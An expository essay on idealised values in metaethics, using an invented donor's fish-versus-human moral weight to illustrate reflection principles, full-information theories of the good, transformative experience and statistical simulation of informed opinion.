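# Estimating a person's idealised values by learning, moral reflection and simulation

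## What idealised values are and what it means to estimate them

A person's idealised values are what that person would value after a specified improvement in knowledge, reasoning and time to reflect. The idea belongs to ethics and to metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. People change their minds about what matters, and many of these changes later seem to them like corrections, because they had a fact wrong or hadn't noticed that two of their convictions conflicted. Someone who has made a few such corrections can reasonably wonder which of their present convictions they would also revise if they had a thousand years to think, with good books and honest people to talk to. Nobody can reflect for that long, so they can only estimate what they would conclude.

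Dana, an invented donor, has a practical version of the problem. She gives away part of her income each year and cannot decide how much weight a fish's suffering should have against a human's. If a friend asks her on the spot, she says that two hundred fish count for as much as one human who suffers equally badly, which is a weight of 0.005. She does not trust the figure. It took her a few seconds, she has read almost nothing about fish, and she suspects that a year of study would change it. (Dana's numbers are as invented as she is, and serve only to keep the arithmetic easy.)

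Real donors face the same question. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, written for a grant-maker then called the Open Philanthropy Project, Muehlhauser (2017) imagines a fixed sum of money that could greatly improve the welfare of 10,000 rainbow trout, 1,000 pigs or 100 adult humans. If we ignore the pigs and assume that each individual gains equally, anyone who gives a trout more than a hundredth of a human's moral weight should spend the money on the trout. Dana helps the humans at a weight of 0.005, but she would help the trout at 0.02.

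### Idealising subjectivism

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the name "idealising subjectivism" for a popular view about what makes things valuable. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable (valuable for its own sake) relative to a person if and only if the person would have certain evaluative attitudes towards it after an idealisation procedure; it is valuable because the person would have those attitudes. Evaluative attitudes include desires, commitments and judgements that a thing is good. Versions of the view differ over the procedure, but most include full information, which means knowing and vividly grasping every fact relevant to a choice. Many add long reflection or the removal of inconsistencies.

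According to idealising subjectivism, a person's idealised attitudes make things valuable for that person. Idealised attitudes could also match what is valuable without making it so. Suppose that pain is bad whatever anybody thinks about it, and that every fully informed person would notice this. People's idealised attitudes would then match what is valuable in the way that a good thermometer matches the temperature.

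Carlsmith's cases show what kinds of error the procedure should remove. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot with no conscious experience. If he knew this, he would stop caring about it in that way. Giovanni's beliefs are inconsistent, though he may have all his facts right. He thinks that it is impermissible to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is permissible to buy the suit when the money could save a distant child, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two situations. If he had to give up one of these beliefs, he would give up the last. Denny leans towards spending $10,000 on a grand piano, although he knows that giving the money to a malaria charity would save several lives in expectation. He would lean towards donating it if he imagined more vividly what saving those lives means.

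Alfred's case is the easy one, because he still cares about creatures that feel after he learns that the robot isn't one of them. Idealising Giovanni's values means choosing which of his three convictions to keep, and someone else with the same convictions might choose differently. In Denny's case, someone could object that he could also imagine the piano more vividly. Dana may well be making all three kinds of mistake at once. She could be wrong about how fish nerves work, she may judge a dog and a tuna by standards she cannot reconcile, and she has never watched a fish suffocate.

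Over several decades, moral philosophers moved from idealising an observer who is nobody in particular to idealising the actual person. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) explained rightness by the reactions of an observer who knows all the non-moral facts, imagines them vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) held that a person's desire is rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) treated the informed self as an adviser to the actual one. For example, a traveller with an upset stomach craves milk without knowing that he is dehydrated; his informed self, considering the traveller's condition, would want him to want clear fluids. David Lewis's *Dispositional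 Theories of Value* (1989) tied a thing's value to whether people would desire to desire it under the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) equated a person's reasons with what a fully rational version of that person would want the actual person to do, and argued that all fully rational people would converge.

If Smith's last claim is right, anyone's careful conclusion about fish is evidence about Dana's. Otherwise, other people's conclusions help her only to the extent that those people resemble her. Muehlhauser expects some convergence, but too little for all the readers of his report to arrive at roughly the same values.

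### What makes something good, and what is evidence of it

Idealising subjectivism holds that a person's idealised values constitute what is good relative to that person. A weaker claim is that idealised values are useful evidence about what the person should value. A moral realist, who holds that moral truths do not depend on anyone's attitudes, can reject the first claim and still accept the second, reasoning that a better-informed and more careful version of the person is more likely to find those truths.

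Lukas Gloor, in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, argues that idealised values are worth pursuing whether or not an objective morality exists. If one exists, a person's idealised values can hopefully track it, and if they cannot, the person never had a chance of finding it. If none exists, they still point to something that matters to the person. Muehlhauser wrote his report so that both realists and anti-realists could use it. A realist can read his "moral judgment" as a best judgement of the moral facts, and some anti-realists can read it as a best guess about what Muehlhauser would value with more knowledge and more time. Carlsmith's conclusion is weaker than the strong claim. In a passage that Gloor quotes with approval, he says that people can choose how much authority to give the results of idealisation processes.

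The two claims differ in how much can go wrong. The endpoint is the set of values Dana would hold at the end of her reflection. If endpoints constitute what is good relative to her, and the procedure is the right one, then only her estimate of the endpoint can be mistaken. If endpoints are evidence of what is good, her estimate could be wrong about the endpoint, and the endpoint itself could be mistaken. The same methods can improve her estimate of the endpoint in both cases, so a donor can use them without deciding which claim is true.

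The choice of procedure is harder to postpone. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note that many fields define idealised preferences, typically as those a person would have with rational reflection, full information, enough time and no pressure, and claim that respecting these is what truly serves the person's interest. They reply that such requirements are themselves preferences about preferences. Some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives, so calm study would be the wrong test for them. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak preference about preferences should not automatically override a strong first-order preference. Because these requirements are themselves preferences, a phrase such as "what Dana would want if she were fully informed" does not define a specific quantity until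 somebody says how she is to become informed and by whose standards.

### Environment and strategy

Gloor divides a reflection procedure into two parts. The reflection environment is the time, information, tools and company the person has to work with. The reflection strategy is how the person uses them, including when to treat a question as settled.

Gloor's favourite environment is a comfortable place, such as a mansion on a lake in the forest, with a superintelligent AI adviser that knows the schools of philosophy and tries to advise neutrally. Visitors can talk to simulations of historical figures, study what other people concluded from their reflection, and run experiments on simulated copies of themselves, for instance to learn whether they would hold different values if they had read the same authors in a different order. Nearly everything else about how a person reflects is a matter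 of strategy. Dana might begin by reading all the research on pain in fish, or she might first write down the principles she would never give up and test everything against them. Gloor places strategies on a scale from conservative to open-minded, according to how early the person forms firm convictions.

Small features of the environment can matter a good deal. Years of solitude may cause loneliness and boredom, which could affect the result, while companions bring a wish to impress them and sympathy for what they happen to value. Gloor also points out that in his lakeside house the outside world stands still. Nobody there is ill or poor and no factory farms are running, so the visitor may be less inclined to build a life around an urgent cause than somebody who meets the same arguments in ordinary life. This could affect Dana, because part of what moves her about fish may be that they are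 suffering now.

A person cannot carry out a procedure of this kind, but Gloor argues that people can still narrow their uncertainty about its outcome. Doing so is worth the time when the gain in clarity outweighs what is lost by acting later or doing less in the meantime. A chess player does something similar when she judges that a position is winning without playing out the game. People with firm convictions find the task easier because they already know some of what they would refuse to give up.

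Muehlhauser gives the clearest account of such judgements. He takes his own moral judgements to be conditional forecasts of what his values would be if he went through a certain idealisation procedure. He treats his present intuitions as mixed evidence for the forecast, because he thinks they come partly from his moral principles and partly from errors, such as a hard-wired disgust at spiders that he does not endorse on reflection. Dana's 0.005 probably has similarly mixed sources. It may come partly from a conviction that simpler minds matter less and partly from the fact that fish do not scream.

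A forecast can also be definite about part of the answer and leave the rest open. Muehlhauser describes hurting his ankle during a game and feeling no pain for about five seconds. He suspects that a video would have shown him already favouring the ankle during that time. If a fish's response to injury is always like those five seconds, he is not sure that he cares about it. He could see that his answer would depend on which kind of response fish have without knowing which kind it is.

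### The quantity to estimate

A little notation keeps the problem straight. Let *R* be the reflection procedure, *p* the person who enters it, and *s* the circumstances of one run, that is, of one carrying-out of the procedure from start to finish. The circumstances include the order in which the person meets the arguments, who else is there, and accidents of mood. The endpoint is then

*w* = *R*(*p*, *s*).

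In general *w* could be a whole system of values, but for Dana it is one number, the weight of a fish's suffering when equal human suffering has weight 1. She does not know *w*, so her estimate is its expected value on her present evidence, E[*w*]. This is the average of the possible endpoints, weighted by probability.

Suppose she thinks it over and gives a 50% chance to ending where she started, at 0.005. She gives 30% to ending at 0.05, because she half expects the research on fish to shake her, and 20% to ending at zero. Then

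E[*w*] = 0.5 × 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.0175.

Her most likely endpoint has not changed, but the estimate is more than three times her quick judgement and is now above 0.01, the weight at which the trout become the better purchase. The average is the right summary for her purpose because the good she does by helping the trout is proportional to *w*. If she neglects the fish and *w* is really 0.05, she passes up five times as much good as she achieves. The calculation depends on the convention of fixing the human's weight at 1 and letting the fish's vary. If she had fixed the fish's weight and averaged over the human's, the result would have been different, and any chance of a fish counting for nothing would have made it infinite.

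The number 0.0175 is a guide to choice under uncertainty, not a prediction of what Dana would say after a thousand years, and no run she considers possible ends there. She does not know herself well enough to say how she would respond to the evidence and arguments, which is uncertainty about *p*, and she also does not know which circumstances *s* to imagine. Better self-knowledge reduces only her uncertainty about *p*. If the endpoint depends heavily on the order or circumstances in which she learns and considers things (path dependence), a spread of endpoints remains however well she knows herself. Some critics think this spread is wide enough to leave the notion of a person's idealised values indeterminate.

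### Why a foreseeable change should already have happened

If Dana accepts the forecast above but goes on using 0.005, she is acting on her first reaction even though she trusts careful study more and expects it, on average, to raise her figure to 0.0175. She is in the same position as a weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain while expecting tonight's better data to put it at 60%, and who should therefore say 60% now.

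Bas van Fraassen, in *Belief and the Will* (1984), stated the principle at work here for beliefs. A person's present probability for a claim *A*, on the supposition that their later probability for it will be *r*, should itself be *r*:

P_now(*A* | P_later(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

This is the reflection principle. Ordinary probability theory supports it when the later self differs only by having learned something new and has revised its beliefs correctly. Suppose Dana is about to read a decisive study of pain in fish. She gives a 40% chance to a finding that would raise her expected weight to 0.04 and a 60% chance to one that would lower it to 0.0025. Her expectation before she reads must be the weighted average of the two, 0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.0025, which is again 0.0175. She can be certain that the study will change her figure, but she cannot coherently expect it to raise the figure on average,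 because any reason to expect that is a reason for a higher figure today.

Much of reflection, however, consists of thinking harder about evidence the person already has, and the theorem does not directly apply there. *Whose expected value?* proposes a principle for this case, called Ideal Reflection. The principle refers to an ideal agent who has the same evidence as the actual person but is a vastly more powerful reasoner and considers far more hypotheses. Let *X* and *Y* be two unknown quantities, such as total welfare under two different charitable programmes, and let E\*[*X*] and E\*[*Y*] be the ideal agent's expectations of them. According to the principle, a person should expect *X* to be greater than *Y* if and only if the person expects E\*[*X*] to be greater than E\*[*Y*]. It uses comparisons because people often cannot put numbers on their expectations.

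Ideal Reflection is a proposed norm that, unlike Dana's average, does not follow from the probability axioms. *Whose expected value?* concedes that the ideal agent is hard to specify and that there is probably no uniquely privileged way to do it. It also suggests that people who applied the principle consistently might become much less certain about the effects of their actions. Dana, for example, could conclude that an ideal reasoner might reach almost any answer, and widen her range without moving its centre.

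The principle also concerns expectations about outcomes, whereas Dana's question is about values. Applying it to her question takes an extra step, which depends on how she regards the endpoint. If endpoints constitute what is good relative to her, *w* is what she wants to know, and E[*w*] is by definition her best estimate of it. If they are evidence, she should move towards E[*w*] to the extent that she takes her reflecting self to be the better judge. On either view, the number she uses when she gives changes, but she doesn't have to feel three times as much sympathy for fish as she did yesterday.

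### Changes that do not count

Suppose a man knows that after ten drinks he will be sure he can drive home safely. This gives him no reason to be sure of it now, because he knows that the drink will cause the belief. Van Fraassen's principle therefore works as a guide only if the later self reached its view in a way that the present self can trust. This condition is harder to apply to values, because there may be no independent test of them, as there is of whether the man can drive safely.

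Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would work on him too. Before reading it, he would call this brainwashing, but afterwards he would say that the book had opened his eyes. He can forecast the change perfectly, but he can't work out from the forecast which description is right. Gloor has a cruder example, a sweet so delicious that many people would abandon all their other values to get more of it. To them, this might feel like being persuaded of a morality centred on sweets.

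One test is whether the influence would have worked whatever its content. If a speaker could have talked Dana into any view, he has given her no reason to adopt the one he chose. The test catches some distortions but misses the novel, which may work because of its content. It also casts doubt on attachments that few people want to disown, such as love of the town where they grew up. Franklin and colleagues consider the process from the person's own perspective. People have preferences about how their preferences should form, as well as about what to prefer. Drawing on earlier work in ethics and behavioural science, Franklin and colleagues count an influence as manipulative if it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice, and they treat learning and deliberately shaping one's own character as permissible.

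A foreseen change gives Dana reason to change her view now only to the extent that she accepts, by her current standards, that the process behind it would correct her view rather than distort it. She should therefore average only over undistorted runs. Suppose that half of her 20% chance of ending at zero comes from runs in which she learns something about fish brains, and the other half from runs in which she just gets tired of feeling guilty at dinner. She discards the second group, which leaves 90% of the original probability, so her estimate rises from 0.0175 to 0.0175/0.9, or about 0.019.

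That correction is small and does not affect her choice, but another might. If every run that ended at 0.05 did so because she had watched footage of fish suffocating on a deck, and she decided that such footage manipulates people, she would have to throw those runs out as well. If she removed only those runs, her estimate would be about 0.0036 and her money would go to the humans. Whether the footage would inform or manipulate her is partly a question about her values, which is why critics of idealisation suspect the method is circular. Dana has to take some view on whether the footage is manipulative before she can calculate her estimate.

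## Learning more: which facts would change what a person values

A person who wants to know how more knowledge would change one of their values can list the beliefs behind it and ask what they would value if each belief were true and if it were false. They can then investigate the beliefs that make the most difference and revise the value to fit what they find.

Dana lists two beliefs about fish. She thinks that they probably feel pain, and she has heard that they forget an injury within seconds. If fish feel pain, she gives their suffering a weight of 0.1. If they do not, the weight is 0, because there is no suffering to count. Their memory turns out to make no difference to her, since she cares about pain while it lasts, so she crosses it off the list. She thinks it 60% likely that fish feel pain, and her estimate is therefore

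E[*w*] = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

This is twelve times her quick judgement of 0.005. If she keeps her conditional weight of 0.1 (the weight she gives if fish feel pain), 0.005 implies only a 5% chance that they do. If she keeps the 60% chance instead, it implies a conditional weight of about 0.008. She believes neither, so she gives up the 0.005, which she produced in seconds without noticing that she was answering two questions at once. She also gives up her earlier forecast of 0.0175, because she made it on the assumption that 0.005 was her most likely endpoint.

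She now looks for evidence about pain. Suppose she hears of an experiment in which injured fish could leave a furnished tank for a bare one with painkiller dissolved in the water. She thinks there is a 90% chance that they would move if fish feel pain, and a 15% chance that they would move if fish do not. She reads on and learns that they moved. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, gives

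P(pain | moved) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.54 / 0.60 = 0.9,

and her estimate rises to 0.09. Had the fish stayed where they were, the probability would have fallen to 15% and the estimate to 0.015.

Neither result would have changed how Dana spends her money. Helping Muehlhauser's trout is the better use of it if she gives them a weight above 0.01. With a conditional weight of 0.1, she does so as long as she thinks the chance that they feel pain is more than 10%. Her choice is more sensitive to the conditional weight. At a 60% chance of pain, she would go back to helping the humans if the conditional weight fell below about 0.017. She may learn more of use by asking where the 0.1 came from than by reading more papers on fish nerves.

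Longer lists are harder to handle because beliefs interact. Whether fish dread what is coming matters only if they can feel it when it comes, so Dana would need a weight for each combination of answers. Ten yes-or-no beliefs give 1,024 combinations. In practice, she has to pick the few beliefs that change her figure most and leave the rest alone.

### What the calculation leaves open

The method works best for derived values, which a person holds because of a belief about what a thing is or what it leads to. Tyndal's *Moderate Idealization and Information Acquisition Responsibilities* uses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A man wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix one from a bottle he believes is gin but that contains petrol. As soon as somebody tells him, he stops wanting to drink it, but he likes gin as much as before.

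Dana's 0.06 comes from her belief about pain in the same way. Her 0.1 might rest on a further belief, for instance that fish do not dread an injury before it happens, and she could then repeat the four steps for that belief. Eventually she will reach a number that does not rest on any further belief. Someone who agreed with her on every fact about fish could still say 0.5 or 0.001, and she could not use the calculation to show that they were wrong.

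Learning facts can still alter such a number by changing how she feels about fish. Full-information accounts of a person's good build on this possibility. They hold, roughly, that what is good for a person is what they would want for themselves if they fully understood their situation and the lives open to them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives two ordinary reasons for looking past what people actually want. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Another person would love pineapple but has never tasted it. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, criticises these accounts but grants the appeal of tying a person's good to something in that person. If a person's good had no connection with their motives, they could fairly ask why they should take an interest in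 it.

Most of this literature is about what is good for the person who has the desires, whereas Dana wants to know how much to care about somebody else. The methods also apply to her question, because they work on any attitude that facts can change, and most of the objections apply too.

### Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy

Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts at times when they could affect it. He called this process "cognitive psychotherapy", though it involves no therapist. He wanted any change in the desire to come from the facts, not from praise, rewards or anybody's prestige.

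The repetition matters because many desires and aversions are learned associations, and a single reminder rarely undoes one. A man who was bitten by a dog when he was four may know that his neighbour's spaniel is harmless and still cross the street to avoid it. If he reminded himself every time he saw the spaniel that it has never hurt anyone, the fear might wear off.

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, retells Brandt's example of a Harvard professor weighing a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. The professor can ask this without undergoing the therapy, but he then has to predict how it would affect his preference.

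Dana could carry out a small part of it. Every evening for a month, she could picture what she has learned about how fish die on a deck and see whether 0.1 still seems right. If the number was low partly because fish make no sound, the exercise might raise it. A conviction that simpler minds matter less would be more likely to survive. But she could just as well spend the month picturing slime and parasites, which are equally real, and end up caring less about fish than when she began. Brandt's test takes no account of why a desire survives, so the result depends heavily on which facts she rehearses.

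### Railton's informed adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, asks the informed person a different question. He imagines giving an actual individual, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of the facts and the laws of nature, including all the facts about A's own body and mind. He calls the result A+. He then asks what A+ would want to want if A+ were in A's actual condition and circumstances, rather than what A+ wants for himself.

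Railton adds the extra step because A and A+ may need different things. A+ already has all the information, so he does not want more, but A may need some badly. In his example, a dehydrated traveller named Lonnie craves milk. Lonnie's informed counterpart, Lonnie-Plus, may not be thirsty at all, but he can see that milk would make Lonnie worse and that clear fluids would help him, even though Lonnie would find them distasteful.

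Brandt's question and Railton's could have different answers for Dana. The answer to Brandt's might be 0.03, the conditional weight she would hold after a full course of cognitive psychotherapy. On Railton's question, an informed Dana who also held 0.03 might want the actual Dana to aim at 0.06, knowing that she forgets about animals she cannot see and would act on only about half of that weight.

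Railton also argues that clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and surroundings, and that Lonnie-Plus recommends them because he knows those facts. The recommendation is not what makes them good for Lonnie. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist would give a particular decay a probability of one fifth because the laws of physics make it one fifth, and the physicist's opinion doesn't affect the decay. Someone trying to find out what is good for Lonnie can therefore study Lonnie without imagining a perfect adviser in detail.

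We can also check the answer in Lonnie's case. Railton describes a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state but wants clear fluids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless, which is evidence that Tad's wants matched his interests better than Lonnie's matched his. Dana gets no comparable sign when she gives a fish the right weight. She may feel better about herself after raising or lowering the figure, but that feeling isn't evidence that the new figure is right.

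### One mind and many lives

Sobel (1994) concludes in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. The essayist Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. To judge which of a person's possible lives is best, the informed self has to know what each of them is like. It may miss things that only experience reveals unless it lives through them, in which case it either remembers the earlier lives while living the later ones or forgets them.

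If the simulated person remembers its earlier lives, it cannot live the later ones as the original person would, because someone who remembers forty earlier loves cannot experience a first love. If it forgets them, it can experience each life as the original person would, but the self that judges each life at its end has been shaped by that life. The hermit may prefer the hermit's life and the politician the politician's, and nobody has supplied a rule for combining their verdicts or a reason to follow one over the other.

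Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering character. Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, illustrates the point with ice cream. Someone who tries liquorice and then peach keeps the same tastes throughout, so they can compare the two. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness is different, because it means choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that it would have no settled personality from which to prefer either.

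Rosati has a separate objection that applies even if such an adviser is possible. A person's good has to connect with what the person cares about, and the adviser may care about other things. For example, if a woman freely tells her friends their faults, her adviser needs empathy to understand how this hurts them. If she has no empathy herself, the adviser's wishes may not matter to her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self is obsessed with it. In Dana's case, the worry is that a self who could fully understand what a fish goes through would have sympathies that Dana lacks, and that the number that self gives would mean nothing to her.

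Beaulieu (1997) answers this well by noting that people's motives include ideals about what sort of person to be. Dana does not want to be someone who overlooks suffering because it is silent, so the opinion of a more sympathetic Dana carries weight with her. The chocolate-hater, by contrast, has no ambition to love chocolate. Because this answer depends on the ideals a person actually has, it gives a thoroughly callous person no reason to listen to a more sympathetic version of themselves.

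Critics have also questioned whether the informed self needs to live all those lives. Norlin points out that Rosati shows that an ideal adviser is puzzling to imagine, not that one is impossible. Anton Tupa, whose doctoral thesis Gwern discusses, thinks that ordinary factual knowledge of a life could be enough to judge it, and has trouble seeing how knowing what something is like could be evaluative in any important sense. This view seems too hasty about pain, since someone who had never felt any would lack something that matters to the judgement. It is more plausible for many other details of a life.

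Gwern replies that Sobel's argument only works against an adviser that must never make a mistake. An adviser that is allowed to make mistakes can forget things and still be useful. In one proposal that Gwern summarises, the adviser compares lives two at a time and declares a tie whenever it cannot tell which is better. Railton had already allowed that several sets of wants might be equally good for a person.

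This is enough for Dana, who needs only a better figure than her present one, not a perfect ranking of all her possible lives. It is less satisfactory for someone who thinks that idealised attitudes make things valuable, because the informed self would have to be wrong about something. The philosopher David Enoch, in a passage quoted by one of Gwern's readers, uses the example of a watch. People keep its battery charged because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and nobody would need to charge the battery.

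### The same facts in words and on film

Facts always reach a person in some form, and Velleman objects that the form can change the person's response. An accurate sentence, diagram or film may convey the same information but move the same person in different ways. Brandt asks for an ideally vivid presentation, but this does not settle which medium to use.

Suppose that Dana reads a page on how fish suffocate and keeps her conditional weight at 0.1. After several minutes of footage, she would put it at 0.3. After an hour with a chart comparing fish brains with human ones, she would put it at 0.01. The page and the footage also depend on this chart for their facts. Multiplying each weight by a 60% chance that fish feel pain gives estimates of 0.06, 0.18 and 0.006. At the last estimate, she would give her money to the humans.

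Velleman adds that no actual person could know everything. A person's mind would have to change considerably to make that possible, and many different changes would do. Each might bring different desires. If so, there may be no single answer to what Dana would want if she knew everything, even with every fact about fish fixed in advance.

Railton saw part of this problem, noting that giving people information may disturb the preferences one hopes to measure, as asking about preferences sometimes does. He calls for a "perturbation theory" to correct for the disturbance and does not think that the problem alone justifies scepticism. He also suggests how a definite answer could exist. People are often confident about the effects of small changes, for example that Lonnie would no longer want to act on his craving if he learned what milk would do to him. A long series of such changes might lead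 to A+, provided that their order does not matter. Railton calls this condition a big "if", and critics who suspect path dependence deny that it holds.

Dana can reduce the problem without solving it. Because the weight is a comparison, she can try to make both sides equally vivid. For every film she watches of a suffocating fish, she can watch one of a person with an illness that her money would treat. She can also look at the same facts presented in several ways and see how much her answer changes. If it hardly changes, Velleman's objection makes little difference in her case. If it jumps from 0.01 to 0.3, she must either decide which presentation she trusts or accept that her uncertainty covers the whole range.

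### Limiting the demand to relevant facts

Requiring less than full information avoids much of this trouble. Murphy (1999) observes that theories with a more modest information condition might escape Sobel's and Rosati's criticisms, which target full information. Norlin suggests asking what a person would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing, and thinks Rosati might accept such an account. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. For Dana, this would mean a calm year with the research on fish, without any change to her brain.

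Loeb objects that if only available facts count, a person's good depends implausibly on the science of their day. Dana's idealised weight would change when a laboratory published its results, though nothing about her or the fish had changed. To avoid this, she could ask for all the facts relevant to her question, including any not yet discovered.

She then has to say which facts are relevant. If a fact is relevant whenever it would change her response, the slime and the parasites are relevant. If it is relevant only when it *should* change her response, she can't choose the facts without already having some of the values she was looking for. Tyndal raises a similar difficulty for the political philosopher Gerald Gaus, who holds that people have the reasons they would reach through a "respectable amount" of good reasoning with the available information. An unread letter on the table seems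 to count as available, but a course in electromagnetic theory does not, even though the person could take one. Tyndal argues that any such account needs a standard for what people can fairly be expected to find out, partly because it is authoritarian to demand that they act on reasons they cannot reach.

*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) argues that the adviser, Railton's informed self, is also limited, because it cannot want the actual person to want anything that would be irrational for that person to want. The person must be able to come to the desire rationally, which limits the advice to what the informed self could reliably convey. If the case for 0.03 rests on ideas that Dana could never follow, her informed self cannot reasonably want her to adopt that figure.

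Nobody is making demands on Dana, so she can choose her own standard for which facts count. She might include every fact about what happens to a fish and how its nervous system responds, and exclude facts about how fish look and smell. Somebody with other values might choose different facts. Once she has a list, she can ask how much weight she would give fish after a year spent studying it, which leaves much less room for interpretation.

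### Experiences that teach what nothing else can

Some of what Dana does not know may be impossible to list. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) asks the reader to imagine having a single chance to become a modern kind of vampire that drinks only animal blood. All the reader's friends have already become vampires. They love their new lives and say that no human can understand what it is like. Paul argues that the reader cannot choose rationally by comparing how the two lives would feel, because a human cannot imagine what being a vampire is like.

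The argument depends on two kinds of change. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it. Tasting durian, a pungent Asian fruit, for the first time is an example. Someone choosing between durian and pineapple for breakfast may know how much they like pineapple, but if they have never had durian, they can't assign a value to its taste. This hardly matters at breakfast, where they can flip a coin. An experience is personally transformative if it changes who the person is and what they care about. Paul is concerned with choices that involve both kinds of change, such as whether to have a first child, or whether to get a cochlear implant for someone who was born deaf and has built a life in the Deaf community.

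If Paul is right, the method of this section fails at its second step for experiences of this kind. Dana could work out what weight she would give if fish moved towards painkillers. She might suspect that her figure would also change if she had lived through months of severe pain, or worked a season on a trawler. But she cannot find out by imagining these experiences, because she would need to have had them to know what they are like.

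### Whether testimony fills the gap

Other people have had many of these experiences and can describe them. Paul accepts their testimony as evidence but thinks it is incomplete, and she particularly doubts the vampires' testimony because they now have the preferences of vampires. A person could instead decide using statistics about how such changes turn out for people in general. Paul finds this unsatisfying because it leaves out the person's own perspective on a choice about their life.

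The objection is weakest in the case of the durian. Suppose Dana finds ten people who share her tastes in other food, and eight of them love durian while two cannot stand it. On a scale where pineapple scores 5, a durian she loved would score 9 and one she hated would score 0. The durian's expected score is 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2, which is higher than pineapple's, so she should order the durian. She can make this choice without knowing what durian tastes like, but she does need the ten people to resemble her, since even chefs disagree sharply about the fruit.

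Dana can learn less from testimony about becoming a vampire than from testimony about eating durian. If all her friends are delighted to be vampires, she has excellent evidence that she would be delighted too. But their reports are no evidence that the change would correct her values, because a bite that made everybody pleased to have been bitten would produce the same reports. Eating durian doesn't change her standards, so her later satisfaction answers the question she asked beforehand, whereas the bite may replace those standards.

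Testimony about an experience is more useful to Dana when the witness can explain what changed his mind. Suppose a deckhand tells her that he thought fish thrashed by reflex until he saw them avoid a place where a hook had injured them. He has given her a reason that she can check and weigh by her present standards. If he says only that she would understand after a season at sea, she learns something about how her values might change, but not whether to welcome the change. Paul suggests choosing according to whether one wants to discover who one will become. That may suit a prospective parent, but it is little help in deciding how much weight to give a fish's suffering, because the decision affects the fish whatever Dana discovers about herself.

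No one can tell her firsthand what it is like to be a fish, which is the experience that matters most to her estimate. But people who have studied or caught fish can tell her how their own views changed.

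## Using better-informed people as evidence

A deckhand can tell Dana why he changed his mind about fish, but he may be unusual. She would learn more from many people who resemble her but know more than she does. If they tend to give fish more weight than similar people who know as little as she does, that is some evidence that she would also give fish more weight if she learned what they know.

This inference works only if their knowledge explains why their views differ from Dana's. Dana would also have to respond to that knowledge roughly as they did, and accept that it corrected their view rather than distorting it. Political scientists have the most experience with this kind of inference, because many voters know little about politics and researchers want to estimate what they would prefer if they knew more.

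### Simulating an informed opinion

In *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003), the political scientist Scott Althaus used a statistical method to estimate what the public would think if it were better informed. The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij explains the method in *The case for modelled democracy* (2022) and proposes using it to run elections. Researchers ask a sample of people for their opinions on various policies, record characteristics such as age, income, religion and party, and give everyone a short test of political knowledge. They then fit a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a person holds an opinion from their test score and characteristics. Finally, they raise each person's score to the maximum, leave the other characteristics as they are, and recalculate the probability. The average of the new probabilities is their estimate of the share of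 an informed public that would hold the opinion.

Suppose a survey asks whether the law should make fish farms stun fish before killing them, and includes ten factual questions about fish. Let *K* be the number a person answers correctly. For people of Dana's age, education and income, the fitted model is

P(support) = logistic(−1 + 0.2*K*), where logistic(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

Dana gets three right, so the expression in brackets is −0.4 and the probability that she supports the law is 40%. With *K* = 10, the expression is 1 and the probability is 73%. Out of 1,000 people like her who scored 3, about 400 would support the law now and about 730 would if they knew all ten answers.

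Knowledge may affect some people more than others, so researchers can add interactions, which are terms that let the effect of *K* depend on a personal characteristic. Let *A* be 1 for people who grew up fishing and 0 for everyone else, and suppose the model becomes

P(support) = logistic(−1 + 0.2*K* − 0.15*AK*).

The figures for people who never fished stay the same. For those who did, support rises only from 30% at *K* = 3 to 38% at *K* = 10. If Dana spent her childhood summers fishing with her grandfather, she would probably still oppose the law after learning all the answers. Without the interaction, a researcher would apply a single effect of knowledge to both groups and overstate how much Dana's view would change. The method compares people who share a profile but differ in what they know, so, as Ahlstrom-Vij stresses, it doesn't simply give everyone the opinions of the best-informed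 people.

Althaus found that full information would change an individual's probability of holding an opinion by 12.8 percentage points on average, while the public's overall support for a position would change by 6.5 points. The collective figure is smaller because opposite changes cancel. If half of a group become 20 points more likely to support a law and the other half become 10 points less likely, the average individual change is 15 points, but the group's support rises by only 5. Dana should pay more attention to the individual figure, because other people's changes don't offset her own.

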